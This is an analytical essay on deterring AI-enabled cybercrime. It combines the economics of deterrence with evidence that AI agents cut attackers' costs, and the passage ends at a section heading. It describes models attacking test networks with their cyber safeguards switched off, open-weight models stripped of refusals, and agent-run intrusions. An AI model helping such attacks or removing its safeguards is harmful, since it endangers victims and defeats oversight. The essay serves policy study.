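# Deterring AI misuse when attacks become cheap: attribution, punishment and imposed costs

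## Deterrence, attribution and what AI has made cheap

Deterrence means discouraging offences by making them unprofitable or risky. Criminal law and military strategy both rely on it. Artificial intelligence makes deterrence harder because an AI system can now do much of the work behind each additional hacking attempt, scam or propaganda account for very little money, so an offender can afford to fail nearly every time.

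Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, divides attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, thrill seekers, insiders and hacktivists, who attack for a political or social cause. A threat that deters one group may have no effect on another. Lohn points out that many criminals live in countries that shield them from their foreign victims, and some take direction from those countries' governments.

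In a simple example, a fraudster uses an AI agent to send small companies false invoices in the name of their real suppliers. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that can carry out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. The agent finds out who supplies each company, writes to the bookkeepers and answers their replies.

Deterrence by punishment discourages an offence by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as prison, a fine or loss of assets. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making it likely to fail or yield little. If bookkeepers ring the supplier before paying into an unfamiliar account, most fake invoices earn nothing, and the fraudster may give up. Unlike punishment, denial works even when nobody can identify the offender.

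Attribution means establishing which machine, person or state is behind an act, with enough confidence to respond. An investigator may trace an attack to a rented server in a day but never learn who rented it, or may learn the renter's name and then discover that that person works for a foreign intelligence service. The amount of proof needed depends on the response, since blocking a server requires far less evidence than convicting a person.

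If the police cannot reach a fraudster, a government can still impose sanctions, which are orders that freeze a named person's or organisation's assets and forbid others to do business with them. Sanctions are one form of cost imposition, which means raising an offender's expenses or losses by any means, including seizures, exposure, bans and better defence. Cost imposition can succeed where deterrence fails, because a fraudster who loses a server every week may get less done even if they are as willing to offend as before.

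### Fixed costs and marginal cost

An offender's fixed costs are those of learning the trade, getting the tools and putting together a team. They are incurred once, regardless of the number of attempts. Marginal cost is the cost of one more attempt once the tools are in place. With fixed costs F and marginal cost c, n attempts cost F + cn.

Suppose a fraudster once had to spend $5,000 on skills and tools, plus $10 of labour on each well-researched email. A thousand attempts would have cost $15,000. If the fixed costs fall to $500 and the cost of each email falls to five cents, a thousand attempts cost $550 and ten thousand cost $1,000.

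Lower fixed costs let people start who never could have before, and a lower marginal cost lets those already active try far more often. AI has cut both, though unevenly, and the evidence is better for some parts than for others.

Attack tools were already cheap before AI, and criminals had been renting them to one another for years. The most visible example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Acting in Self-Defense*, Williams describes developers who lease ransomware to partners, who typically keep 70% of the takings, and says that starting a criminal business often costs under $500. Williams gives no source for the $500 figure, so it is best read as a rough indication. If it is close to right, AI could not have saved criminals much money on tools.

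Skill was the more serious barrier, and that has changed abruptly. In an earlier study, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gave people up to eight hours to solve a set of hacking exercises with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically trained users nearly always failed the harder exercises, and AI help made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent solved each of them in under an hour. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, a person stepped in only when a process hung, and the whole set cost less than $20. No one was actively defending the targets, but the ability to solve such puzzles was largely what used to separate a capable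 intruder from an amateur.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that skill still matters. It mentions a subscription tool for writing malicious code that sells from $300, and objects that the output of such tools is full of errors an unskilled buyer cannot recognise. On that view, the tools mainly help moderately skilled groups, who know enough to check the work but used to lack the people to do it. The RAND result makes this view hard to maintain for agents built by the leading companies, though it may well remain true of the tools criminals sell one another.

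Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which one person's AI agents broke into a company's network. The investigators, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimate that the same work would take several coordinated teams of human testers around two weeks. Their information about the tools came partly from the attacker, who said during ransom negotiations that the agents ran on leading AI models. The attacker had reason to sound formidable during those negotiations, but the evidence for the break-in itself doesn't depend on the attacker's claims.

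### What a break-in costs

Lohn cites cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million, so nobody can give a single price for a cyberattack. Researchers can, however, choose one target and measure the cost of attacking it with an AI model.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs without human help. Experts had reviewed the security design of this network, Zero Energy, and unlike earlier test networks it had no weak route left in on purpose. The older GPT-6 Astra compromised it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to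 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The cheapest run cost about $50.

The conditions of the test matter a good deal for what $168 means:

- The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, meaning the training and filters that normally make it refuse or limit help with hacking. An ordinary customer does not get the model in that state.
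- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. Its size could have made the attack harder or easier, since a small network has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The models had no internet access.

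The $168 figure is closer to the price of the computing work once an attacker is already inside and nobody is looking than to the price of breaking into a company. The absence of defenders is probably the largest gap between the test and a real attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses (100% against 85%) but hardly better at evasion (52% against 51%). It also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which appears to conflict with the institute's later result for the same model. The two groups may mean different things by "hardened", and the extra starting access may explain part of the difference. However, the institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

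The $168 figure also shouldn't be read as a market price, because the cost of a successful attack depends on how often attempts succeed. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in the test, so its cost per attempt and cost per success were the same. Against a target where one attempt in a hundred works, each success would cost $16,800. The fraudster's emails cost five cents each, so even if only one in ten thousand succeeds, each paid invoice costs $500, which is why cheap attempts suit fraud so well. Defenders can raise the cost per success by making attempts fail more often, even if the cost per attempt stays the same.

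Safeguards only protect a model that its developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. Anyone with a copy can remove its refusals, the developer cannot withdraw it, and there are no provider logs (the company's records of accounts, payments and requests) for investigators to obtain. The capabilities of open-weight models therefore matter as much as those of the best models.

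In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. On short tasks testing particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it, but the institute considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

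They are also cheaper. At advertised prices, each run of a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the models did not get equally far. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around the eleventh of 32 steps, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Short tasks that both models being compared solved every time give a cleaner comparison. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

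If the lag held, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would appear between about March and June 2027. It is far from certain that the lag will hold. The AI Security Institute warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the big jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers' costs are already falling, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, largely because hacking software for AI agents is easy to get and runs on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

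### Where success is still expensive

Unit 42 published a second case in 2026 that shows how little a low-effort attempt may achieve. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai set up an agent that ran on DeepSeek and received instructions through Telegram. On 7 May 2026 the agent searched for installations of one software product with a known flaw, found 84 online, and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because that installation lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent then searched for a more promising product by itself, picked one with 25,209 installations in China, sampled about a hundred of them and found three vulnerable versions. The forms it needed on those machines required a login, and none of its autonomous attempts breached a system.

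Using conventional methods by hand, the same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42's researchers still do not consider AI agents harmless. They say the agent failed by a narrow margin, since targets with laxer settings would have been breached, and they estimate that it did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of attack, so its assessment should be discounted somewhat, but it specifies that a login requirement stopped the agent, which supports the claim that the margin was narrow. The ransomware case shows that agents can succeed on another network when used by another attacker.

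The agent also exposed the hacker. Told to start a file server, it opened the hacker's entire home directory to the internet, including access keys, target lists and session records, which is how the researchers discovered the operation. Delegating the work saved labour but created a new risk of discovery. The hacker had also used DeepSeek through the company's online service rather than a private copy, so the company could keep records of the requests.

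AI has helped attackers least with hands-on physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

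The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no improvement. AI helped much more with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

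The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its null result may no longer hold. RAND's 2025 study of hackers using chatbots also had a null result, and AI agents overturned it within a year. But those agents did the hacking themselves, whereas a biology novice still has to do lab work such as keeping cells alive. The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and reagents, which a real offender would have to acquire, so its completion rates don't account for a large part of the fixed cost.

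The invoice fraudster is much more like the hacker than the biologist. Research, writing and correspondence now cost pennies. But a bookkeeper still has to pay the invoice, and the fraudster has to empty the receiving account before anyone traces the money. The question is what still restrains people when an attempt is nearly free.

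## The decision to offend when an attempt costs almost nothing

An attempt that costs almost nothing may still not be worth making if it could end in prison. The usual way of weighing that risk comes from the economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this account, offenders need no unusual motives, only different costs and benefits from other people.

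Suppose an offence brings in an income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the penalty is f. Becker writes the expected utility of the offence as

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U stands for how much the person values having a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average result, this comes to Y − p·f. To study cheap attempts, it helps to split the income Y into a chance of success, a gain and a cost. An attempt then pays when

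s·b − c > p·f

- s is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- b is the gain from a success. Becker counts income as "monetary plus psychic", so b can include revenge or admiration as well as cash.
- c is the marginal cost, including the offender's own time at whatever it would earn elsewhere.
- p is the chance that the attempt leads to punishment, whether or not it succeeds.
- f is the penalty, as the sum of money that the offender would find equally bad to lose. For a prison term, Becker adds the lost earnings to the value the person places on freedom, so the same sentence costs a high earner more.

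The right-hand side, p·f, is the expected penalty. Fixed costs don't appear because the offender has already incurred them when deciding whether to make one more attempt.

When c was high, it prevented many offences without any help from the police. As c approaches zero, the condition for offending reduces to s·b > p·f, which leaves the expected penalty, p·f, as almost the only deterrent.

### A bet worth $500

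An attempt with a 1% chance of yielding $50,000 is worth $500 on average. If it costs $2,000, the offender loses $1,500 on average, so nobody tries, even where it is legal. If it costs $20, the offender gains $480 on average, so deterrence requires an expected penalty of at least $480. If the offender would find the penalty as bad as losing $500,000, the chance of punishment must be at least 480/500,000, or 0.096%, per attempt.

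| Cost of one attempt | Average profit before any penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$1,500 | none |
| $500 | $0 | none |
| $400 | $100 | 0.02% |
| $100 | $400 | 0.08% |
| $20 | $480 | 0.096% |
| $0.05 | $499.95 | just under 0.1% |

Nearly all of the change in whether a single attempt is worth making happens as its cost falls from $500 to $20. Further reductions barely affect that decision, but they let a person afford more attempts.

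A 0.096% risk of punishment means punishing about one attempt in a thousand. This is harder than it sounds because 99 of every 100 attempts fail, and a bookkeeper who deletes a fake invoice may never tell anyone. If only successful attempts lead to punishment, the police and courts have to punish 9.6% of them to reach that risk.

Most of the old $2,000 would have been labour, and a legal job competes with crime for that labour. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review that concentrates on twenty years of economic research, finds considerable evidence that crime responds to the availability of attractive legal work. Someone who has to give up a month's wages to prepare a fraud has a good reason to keep the job. If an agent prepares the fraud overnight, the same person can keep the job and still commit the fraud. The job still deters to the extent that a conviction would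 end it, but that loss is part of f and counts only if somebody catches the offender.

AI may also increase the expected gain from an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) argue that AI lowers the skill required and makes some attacks more effective, for instance by tailoring a fraudulent email to its reader. They also expect existing groups to branch out into new kinds of crime. Their position paper contains no measurements, but under the formula, more effective attacks could now matter more than further cuts in cost. If the chance of success in the example doubles to 2%, the attempt is worth $1,000 and the risk of punishment needed to deter it roughly doubles, to 0.196%. If the chance stays at 1%, cutting the cost from $20 to nothing raises the necessary risk by only about 4%.

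### Ten thousand attempts and one sentence

So far the offender has made one attempt. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If p is 0.01%, the expected penalty for a single attempt is $50, but an offender who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being convicted at least once.

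Suppose an offender makes 10,000 attempts, has a 63% chance of going to prison once for all of them, and would regard that prison term as equivalent to losing $500,000. The expected penalty is about $316,000, or about $32 per attempt. The threat of prison is therefore a weaker deterrent to each attempt than the 63% chance suggests.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one arrest | Expected penalty per attempt | Expected penalty added by the next attempt |
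|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | $47.58 | $45.24 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | $31.61 | $18.39 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | $5.00 | $0.002 |

A fraud that is unprofitable to attempt once can therefore be profitable in bulk. An attempt that brings in $40 after costs is not worthwhile if the expected penalty is $50. Ten thousand such attempts bring in $400,000, which is more than the expected penalty of $316,000 for all of them.

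Stigler drew a different lesson from the same formula. He thought criminals had a strong incentive to make very few attempts, each for a very large sum, because the risk builds up with each offence and the police learn an offender's habits with each arrest. That fits a burglar or a bank robber. The last column of the table shows the opposite incentive for a fraudster whose attempts are nearly free, since an offender who is already likely to go to prison adds little to that risk by carrying on. As long as each attempt brings in the same profit, the offender in this model does best by making either no attempts or as many as possible.

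The expected penalty per attempt falls in a large run only because the offender finishes the run before being arrested. If the police instead stop the offender at the first attempt they detect, the offender makes about 6,300 attempts on average rather than 10,000, and the expected penalty for each attempt made returns to $50. Police have plenty of time to arrest a swindler who writes every letter by hand before the run is over, but an AI agent can finish before an investigation has properly begun.

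Sending 10,000 emails from one rented server is closer to a single risk than to the 10,000 separate risks the formula assumes, because investigators who identify the renter can tie all the emails to that person. For a given p, this makes the chance of at least one arrest lower than 63%. The formula also holds p constant, but p probably rises with volume, since many complaints about one server attract attention. Stigler also expected the state to pursue repeat offenders more tenaciously. Which effect is larger depends on how much time investigators have, and that time is limited.

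### Why a heavier penalty is a weak substitute for a higher risk

In the simple formula, a larger penalty f can make up for a lower chance of punishment p. If p is stuck at 0.01% when deterrence requires 0.096%, a government could instead raise the penalty from the equivalent of $500,000 to $4.8 million. Becker recognized that this would save money, because catching more offenders requires more spending on police, judges and juries, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. If offenders cared only about the product p·f, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish them very heavily. Becker suggests that this saving explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction.

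Becker also reported that people with judicial experience generally thought the opposite, that certainty deters more than severity. Under the general formula, a 1% rise in p deters more than a 1% rise in f only if the offender likes risk, meaning that they would rather gamble than take the gamble's average value for certain. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes across American states in which certainty usually did have the larger effect. Those estimates are poor evidence. Nagin's chapter *Deterrence* points out that researchers could not determine from studies of that generation whether punishment was reducing crime or crime was changing punishment. They also could not separate deterrence from the effect of keeping people in prison, where they cannot commit most crimes.

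Later research gives better grounds for the judges' view. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review for economists, found that studies consistently show a deterrent effect from increased police presence, but at most a modest effect from lengthening already long sentences. Chalfin and McCrary call the overall evidence for deterrence mixed, but agree that crime responds to police and that there is far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

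Nagin's chapter singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. An imminent threat of prison, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.
- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more for a third serious offence. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people whose second trial had ended in a lesser conviction. The prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented.
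- Raphael and Ludwig found no deterrent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when the adult courts take over and penalties jump. The drop was tiny and not statistically significant.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the adult age put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher. There was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

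Nagin concludes that the first months of a sentence deter much more than later additions. The Hjalmarsson result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that certainty deters, because the young men did think jail had become more likely. It fits Nagin's narrower claim that the certainty of *apprehension* deters more than whatever follows it. The p in Becker's formula combines the probabilities that the police catch the offender, that a court convicts, and that the judge chooses prison. Raising one of these may deter more than raising another by the same amount.

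Raising the risk of arrest can deter more than lengthening the sentence, partly because an arrest does harm in itself. Family and friends may disapprove and an employer may find out, whatever the court later decides. If those consequences are equivalent to a $300,000 loss and the sentence to a $200,000 loss, doubling the risk of arrest doubles the expected penalty, while doubling the sentence raises it by only 40%. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes that repeat offenders already bear the stigma of a criminal label. The threat of arrest should therefore deter newcomers, the people whom cheap tools bring in, more than repeat offenders.

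Longer sentences also fail to deter crime partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to a bulletin from the US Office of Justice Programs.

A risk of arrest still needs a real penalty behind it to deter people. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) objects that researchers usually study certainty by itself, although every punishment also has some severity and speed, and the three interact. In the trial with unpaid fines, for example, people paid because they were almost certain to be jailed if they didn't. Nagin doubts that speed has a clear deterrent effect in theory, because someone who is going to prison anyway may want to get it over with. But when someone commits offences in bulk, an early arrest directly prevents the remaining ones.

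The larger problem is that most of this evidence concerns burglary, robbery, car theft and violence. Much of the effect of police on these crimes comes from officers being visible where someone might otherwise offend, and a person committing invoice fraud from a bedroom doesn't see them. The research gives good reason to doubt that longer sentences would deter online fraud, but weaker reason to believe that more cyber detectives would deter it as effectively as more officers deter street crime.

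#### Offenders who cannot pay

Increasing a financial penalty also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people who cause accidents and cannot pay for all the damage. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In Shavell's model, when people are liable for any accident they cause, careless or not, those with very few assets take no care. Above that level, people take more care the more they own.

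The same arithmetic applies to a fine for fraud. If the fraudster has only $30,000, a $500,000 fine deters no more than a $30,000 fine, and the chance of punishment needed to outweigh a $480 profit rises from 0.096% to 1.6%. Raising the fine to $5 million would not lower that percentage. Hiding money from investigators has the same effect as not having it, because the fine can only take what they find.

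Prison can punish people who have no money to pay a fine, which is one reason why Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, analysed the two penalties both separately and together for offenders of different wealth. But the cost of a prison term to the offender, as Becker defines it, is lowest for people with the poorest prospects outside. Prison is also expensive for the public, whereas a fine raises money. And the punishment cannot exceed a life sentence, however many fake invoices an offender sends.

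#### When small offences carry large penalties

Stigler objected that very heavy penalties for minor offences can leave offenders with no reason to avoid worse ones. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief might as well take $5,000. If a state executes people for a minor assault, it has no heavier penalty left to discourage murder. Stigler called the missing element marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages a person from doing something worse.

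If a government raised the penalty for a fake invoice to the equivalent of $4.8 million to make up for the 0.01% chance of punishment, that penalty would have to be close to the heaviest the law allows. A fraudster who had sent one invoice would then risk little more by locking a hospital's files and demanding a ransom. Stigler proposed making both the penalty and the chance of detection rise with the size of the offence, so that the extra gain from a larger crime never exceeds the extra expected penalty.

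AI makes that gradient more important because someone with a capable agent may be able to move on to a worse offence without first learning the skills it used to require.

Punishment also does less to deter each new attempt as the number of attempts grows. After 10,000 attempts, a fraudster's next one adds about $18 to the expected penalty, and after 100,000 it adds a fifth of a cent. Judges can restore some marginal deterrence by basing sentences on the total loss or the number of victims, but only until they reach the maximum sentence. Longer sentences for the first few attempts leave judges less room to increase the sentence for later ones.

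### Offenders who misjudge the risk or want something other than money

Many people find Becker's offender unrealistic. Real offenders don't make calculations with figures like 0.096%, and some don't want the $50,000. *Future Crime* (Do and Selvadurai, 2025) lists financial gain, espionage, ideology, harassment, revenge and fun among the main motives for cybercrime.

Misjudgement is the easier half of this objection to answer. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, writes that people respond mainly to the risk they perceive, which is often very different from the actual risk. The p in the formula should therefore be the offender's own estimate. Errors in that estimate can help the police. Mapping Ignorance reports an argument from a 2011 article by Steven Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so when the perceived risk is very low, a small change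 in it can have a large effect. A fraudster who thinks a 0.01% risk is 0.1% sees an expected penalty of $500 instead of $50, and so doesn't try for the $480. This gives the police a reason to advertise arrests and to send warnings to young people who are just beginning to offend.

Such overestimates may not last long once people start offending, though. Tyler argues that the experience of punishment shapes how likely people think it is in future, and the experience of escaping punishment presumably does too. A burglar gains that experience slowly, whereas someone using an agent could make 5,000 attempts quickly. If each attempt carried a 0.1% risk, the chance of getting away with all of them would be less than 1%. A sensible person who believed in that risk but had heard nothing from the police after a few months would lower the estimate. Cheap attempts could therefore correct the overestimates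 that deter people from offending, though nobody appears to have tested this on users of AI agents.

The benefit b includes motives other than money, and weak motives start to matter when attempts are cheap. Someone who would get $5 worth of amusement from a prank on a former employer won't attempt it if it costs $20 but will if it costs five cents. Yet such people should be the easiest to deter. An expected penalty of $4.95 is enough, and if the penalty is worth $500,000 to them, that requires punishing about one attempt in 100,000. A committed ideologue may gain so much from an attack, or so welcome the penalty as a mark of sacrifice, that no realistic p·f would deter them.

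A model that can count any satisfaction as a gain risks explaining everything, because any decision to offend or not can be put down to the size of the gain. Becker's version has some content because it predicts that fewer people will offend when p rises and other things stay the same. Becker expressly does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". Imagine a thousand people, of whom 900 would never commit fraud, 60 would commit it whatever the police did, and 40 could go either way. If a higher risk of arrest stops ten of the 40, deterrence has worked, even though the other 990 behave as before. The studies of police presence are evidence that enough people could go either way for policing to reduce street crime.

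It is much less certain how many people are in that position for AI-assisted fraud. Becker observes that nearly all theories of crime agree that a higher chance of punishment reduces offending, but he leaves open whether the reduction is substantial or negligible. The worked example suggests that it could be small over the range of p that police can realistically achieve. With p at 0.01%, doubling the number of offenders caught raises the expected penalty from $50 to $100, which discourages people whose attempts each earn between those amounts. An attempt that earns $480 would still be worth making until police raised p almost tenfold.

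## Why the risk of punishment falls as offences multiply

A tenfold increase in p, an offender's risk of punishment, would be hard to achieve even if the number of offenders stayed the same. When offences grow faster than enforcement capacity, p tends to fall, because police and courts can deal with a smaller share of them. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a study of crime control for the US Department of Justice, calls this enforcement swamping.

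If police can complete K cases a year and N people offend, each offender's risk of punishment is about K/N. Each new offender slightly lowers the risk for the rest, which attracts more offenders. Kleiman compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in large groups.

In a simple example, 50,000 people could commit an online fraud. Each would gain $5,000 a year from it after costs and would find the penalty as bad as losing $500,000. Police can complete 100 cases a year, all of which end in punishment, and every offender is equally likely to be punished. By Becker's condition, offending is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is $500,000 × 100/N when N people offend.

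| People offending | Risk for each | Expected penalty | Does a $5,000 gain pay? | Does a $10,000 gain pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | $500,000 | no | no |
| 5,000 | 2% | $10,000 | no | breaks even |
| 8,000 | 1.25% | $6,250 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 1% | $5,000 | breaks even | yes |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | $2,500 | yes | yes |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | $1,000 | yes | yes |

With a $5,000 gain, the tipping point is 10,000 offenders. If 9,000 people are offending, each faces an expected penalty of about $5,560, so some stop. That raises the risk for the rest, and more stop until nobody is offending. If 11,000 are offending, the expected penalty is about $4,550, so others join in and the risk keeps falling until all 50,000 offend. The only stable outcomes are therefore no fraud and fraud by everyone, even though the police, penalty and people are the same in both.

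If cheaper attacks double the gain to $10,000, the tipping point falls to 5,000. If a new tool then tempts 8,000 people to try the fraud, it spreads to all 50,000, whereas at the old gain it would have died out.

AI can also enlarge the pool of potential offenders. If only 8,000 people had the necessary skills, the number of offenders could never reach the tipping point of 10,000, and fraud could not sustain itself. The trade in rented criminal services had begun to enlarge the pool before AI. Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write in *Tracking the unseen* that this trade let in people with little technical expertise and increased the volume of attacks.

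Stopping the fraud once it is widespread takes far more enforcement than preventing it would have. When all 50,000 people are offending for a $5,000 gain, doubling capacity to 200 cases a year raises the expected penalty only to $2,000, and nobody stops. Raising capacity to 400 cases would quadruple the number of people in prison and still not reduce crime. Just over 500 cases would make the fraud unprofitable for everyone, and most of the extra police could then move to other work. A government that stopped at a moderate increase would wrongly conclude that policing does not work.

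Real crime rates change gradually rather than jumping between nobody offending and everybody offending. Kleiman expects this because people differ in what they stand to gain and in their scruples, and they take time to notice that the risk has changed. The feedback still exists, but nobody knows how strong it is for online crime, where offenders see little of one another's arrests.

### Complaints and convictions

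The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. There were 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and 303,809 in 2010.

The number of convictions is much smaller. In the year to September 2025, federal prosecutors charged 409 people in cases that were mainly about computer fraud, and courts sentenced 172, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report*. For white-collar crime as a whole, prosecutors charged 5,188 people and courts sentenced 4,435.

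One offender may be behind thousands of complaints, so dividing convictions by complaints does not give an offender's risk. Comparing total penalties with total losses avoids that problem. If each of the 4,435 people convicted in federal courts found the punishment as bad as losing $500,000, their penalties add up to about $2.2 billion, roughly a tenth of the losses reported to the FBI. This estimate is inflated by many convictions for tax or health-care fraud with no obvious link to the internet, but it leaves out state courts and other countries. INTERPOL, which coordinates police forces across borders, says its operations in 2025 led to thousands of arrests. For penalties to match the reported losses, courts would have to convict about 37,000 more people a year, with equally severe punishments.

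Enforcement capacity has not kept up either. Federal white-collar convictions fell from 8,567 in the 2011 fiscal year to 4,292 in 2024, according to Punjab Outlook's *Historically Low Prosecution of White-Collar Crime Continued in FY 2024*. They have recovered somewhat lately. *White Collar Crime Convictions for June 2025*, from TRAC, a research centre that obtains case records from the government, puts convictions 33.7% higher than five years earlier, though five years earlier was the first year of the pandemic.

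Victims described 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as involving AI, about 2% of the total. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. AI may be making frauds more lucrative, or victims may be more likely to notice AI in elaborate frauds that would have cost them a lot without it. The 2% is probably too low, since a bookkeeper can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a fake invoice.

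Complaints to one American agency also leave out most of the damage. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a March report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. This includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in business losses and spending on responding to attacks, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, because the report scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world.

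A 20% AI-driven increase in damage would add $100 billion a year, but Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to show it directly. Governments may therefore pass a tipping point without any clear sign in the damage figures. The researchers suggest watching narrower indicators instead, such as AI-generated code in malicious software and hiring in fraud operations.

### When Chinese state groups adopted AI

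One such narrower measurement appeared in August 2026. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research company, found that Chinese state-linked hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated news report, describes scripts and logs that show the groups using DeepSeek at many stages of their work. One group used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

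The logs are good evidence that the groups use AI, but the doubling in attacks is only weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The news report doesn't give a starting number, a period or a method of counting, and it doesn't compare these groups with any that didn't use AI. The Chinese government may have ordered more attacks at about the same time. TeamT5 may also have detected a larger share of the attacks, since AI agents can be as careless as the Zhuhai hacker's agent was.

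Other counts show smaller increases. Lee's opinion article *Dark models* (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10%. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) reports that the American security company CrowdStrike found a 38% rise in targeted intrusions by China-linked groups in 2025. These counts measure different things and stop at the end of 2025, so they don't refute TeamT5, but they make it unwise to assume that Chinese attacks as a whole have doubled.

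Hackers who work for a state usually have little fear of a foreign prison, so overloaded enforcement hardly changes their decisions. Their attacks can still make crime safer for others, because investigators working on espionage cases have less time for fraud.

### Punishing one group at a time

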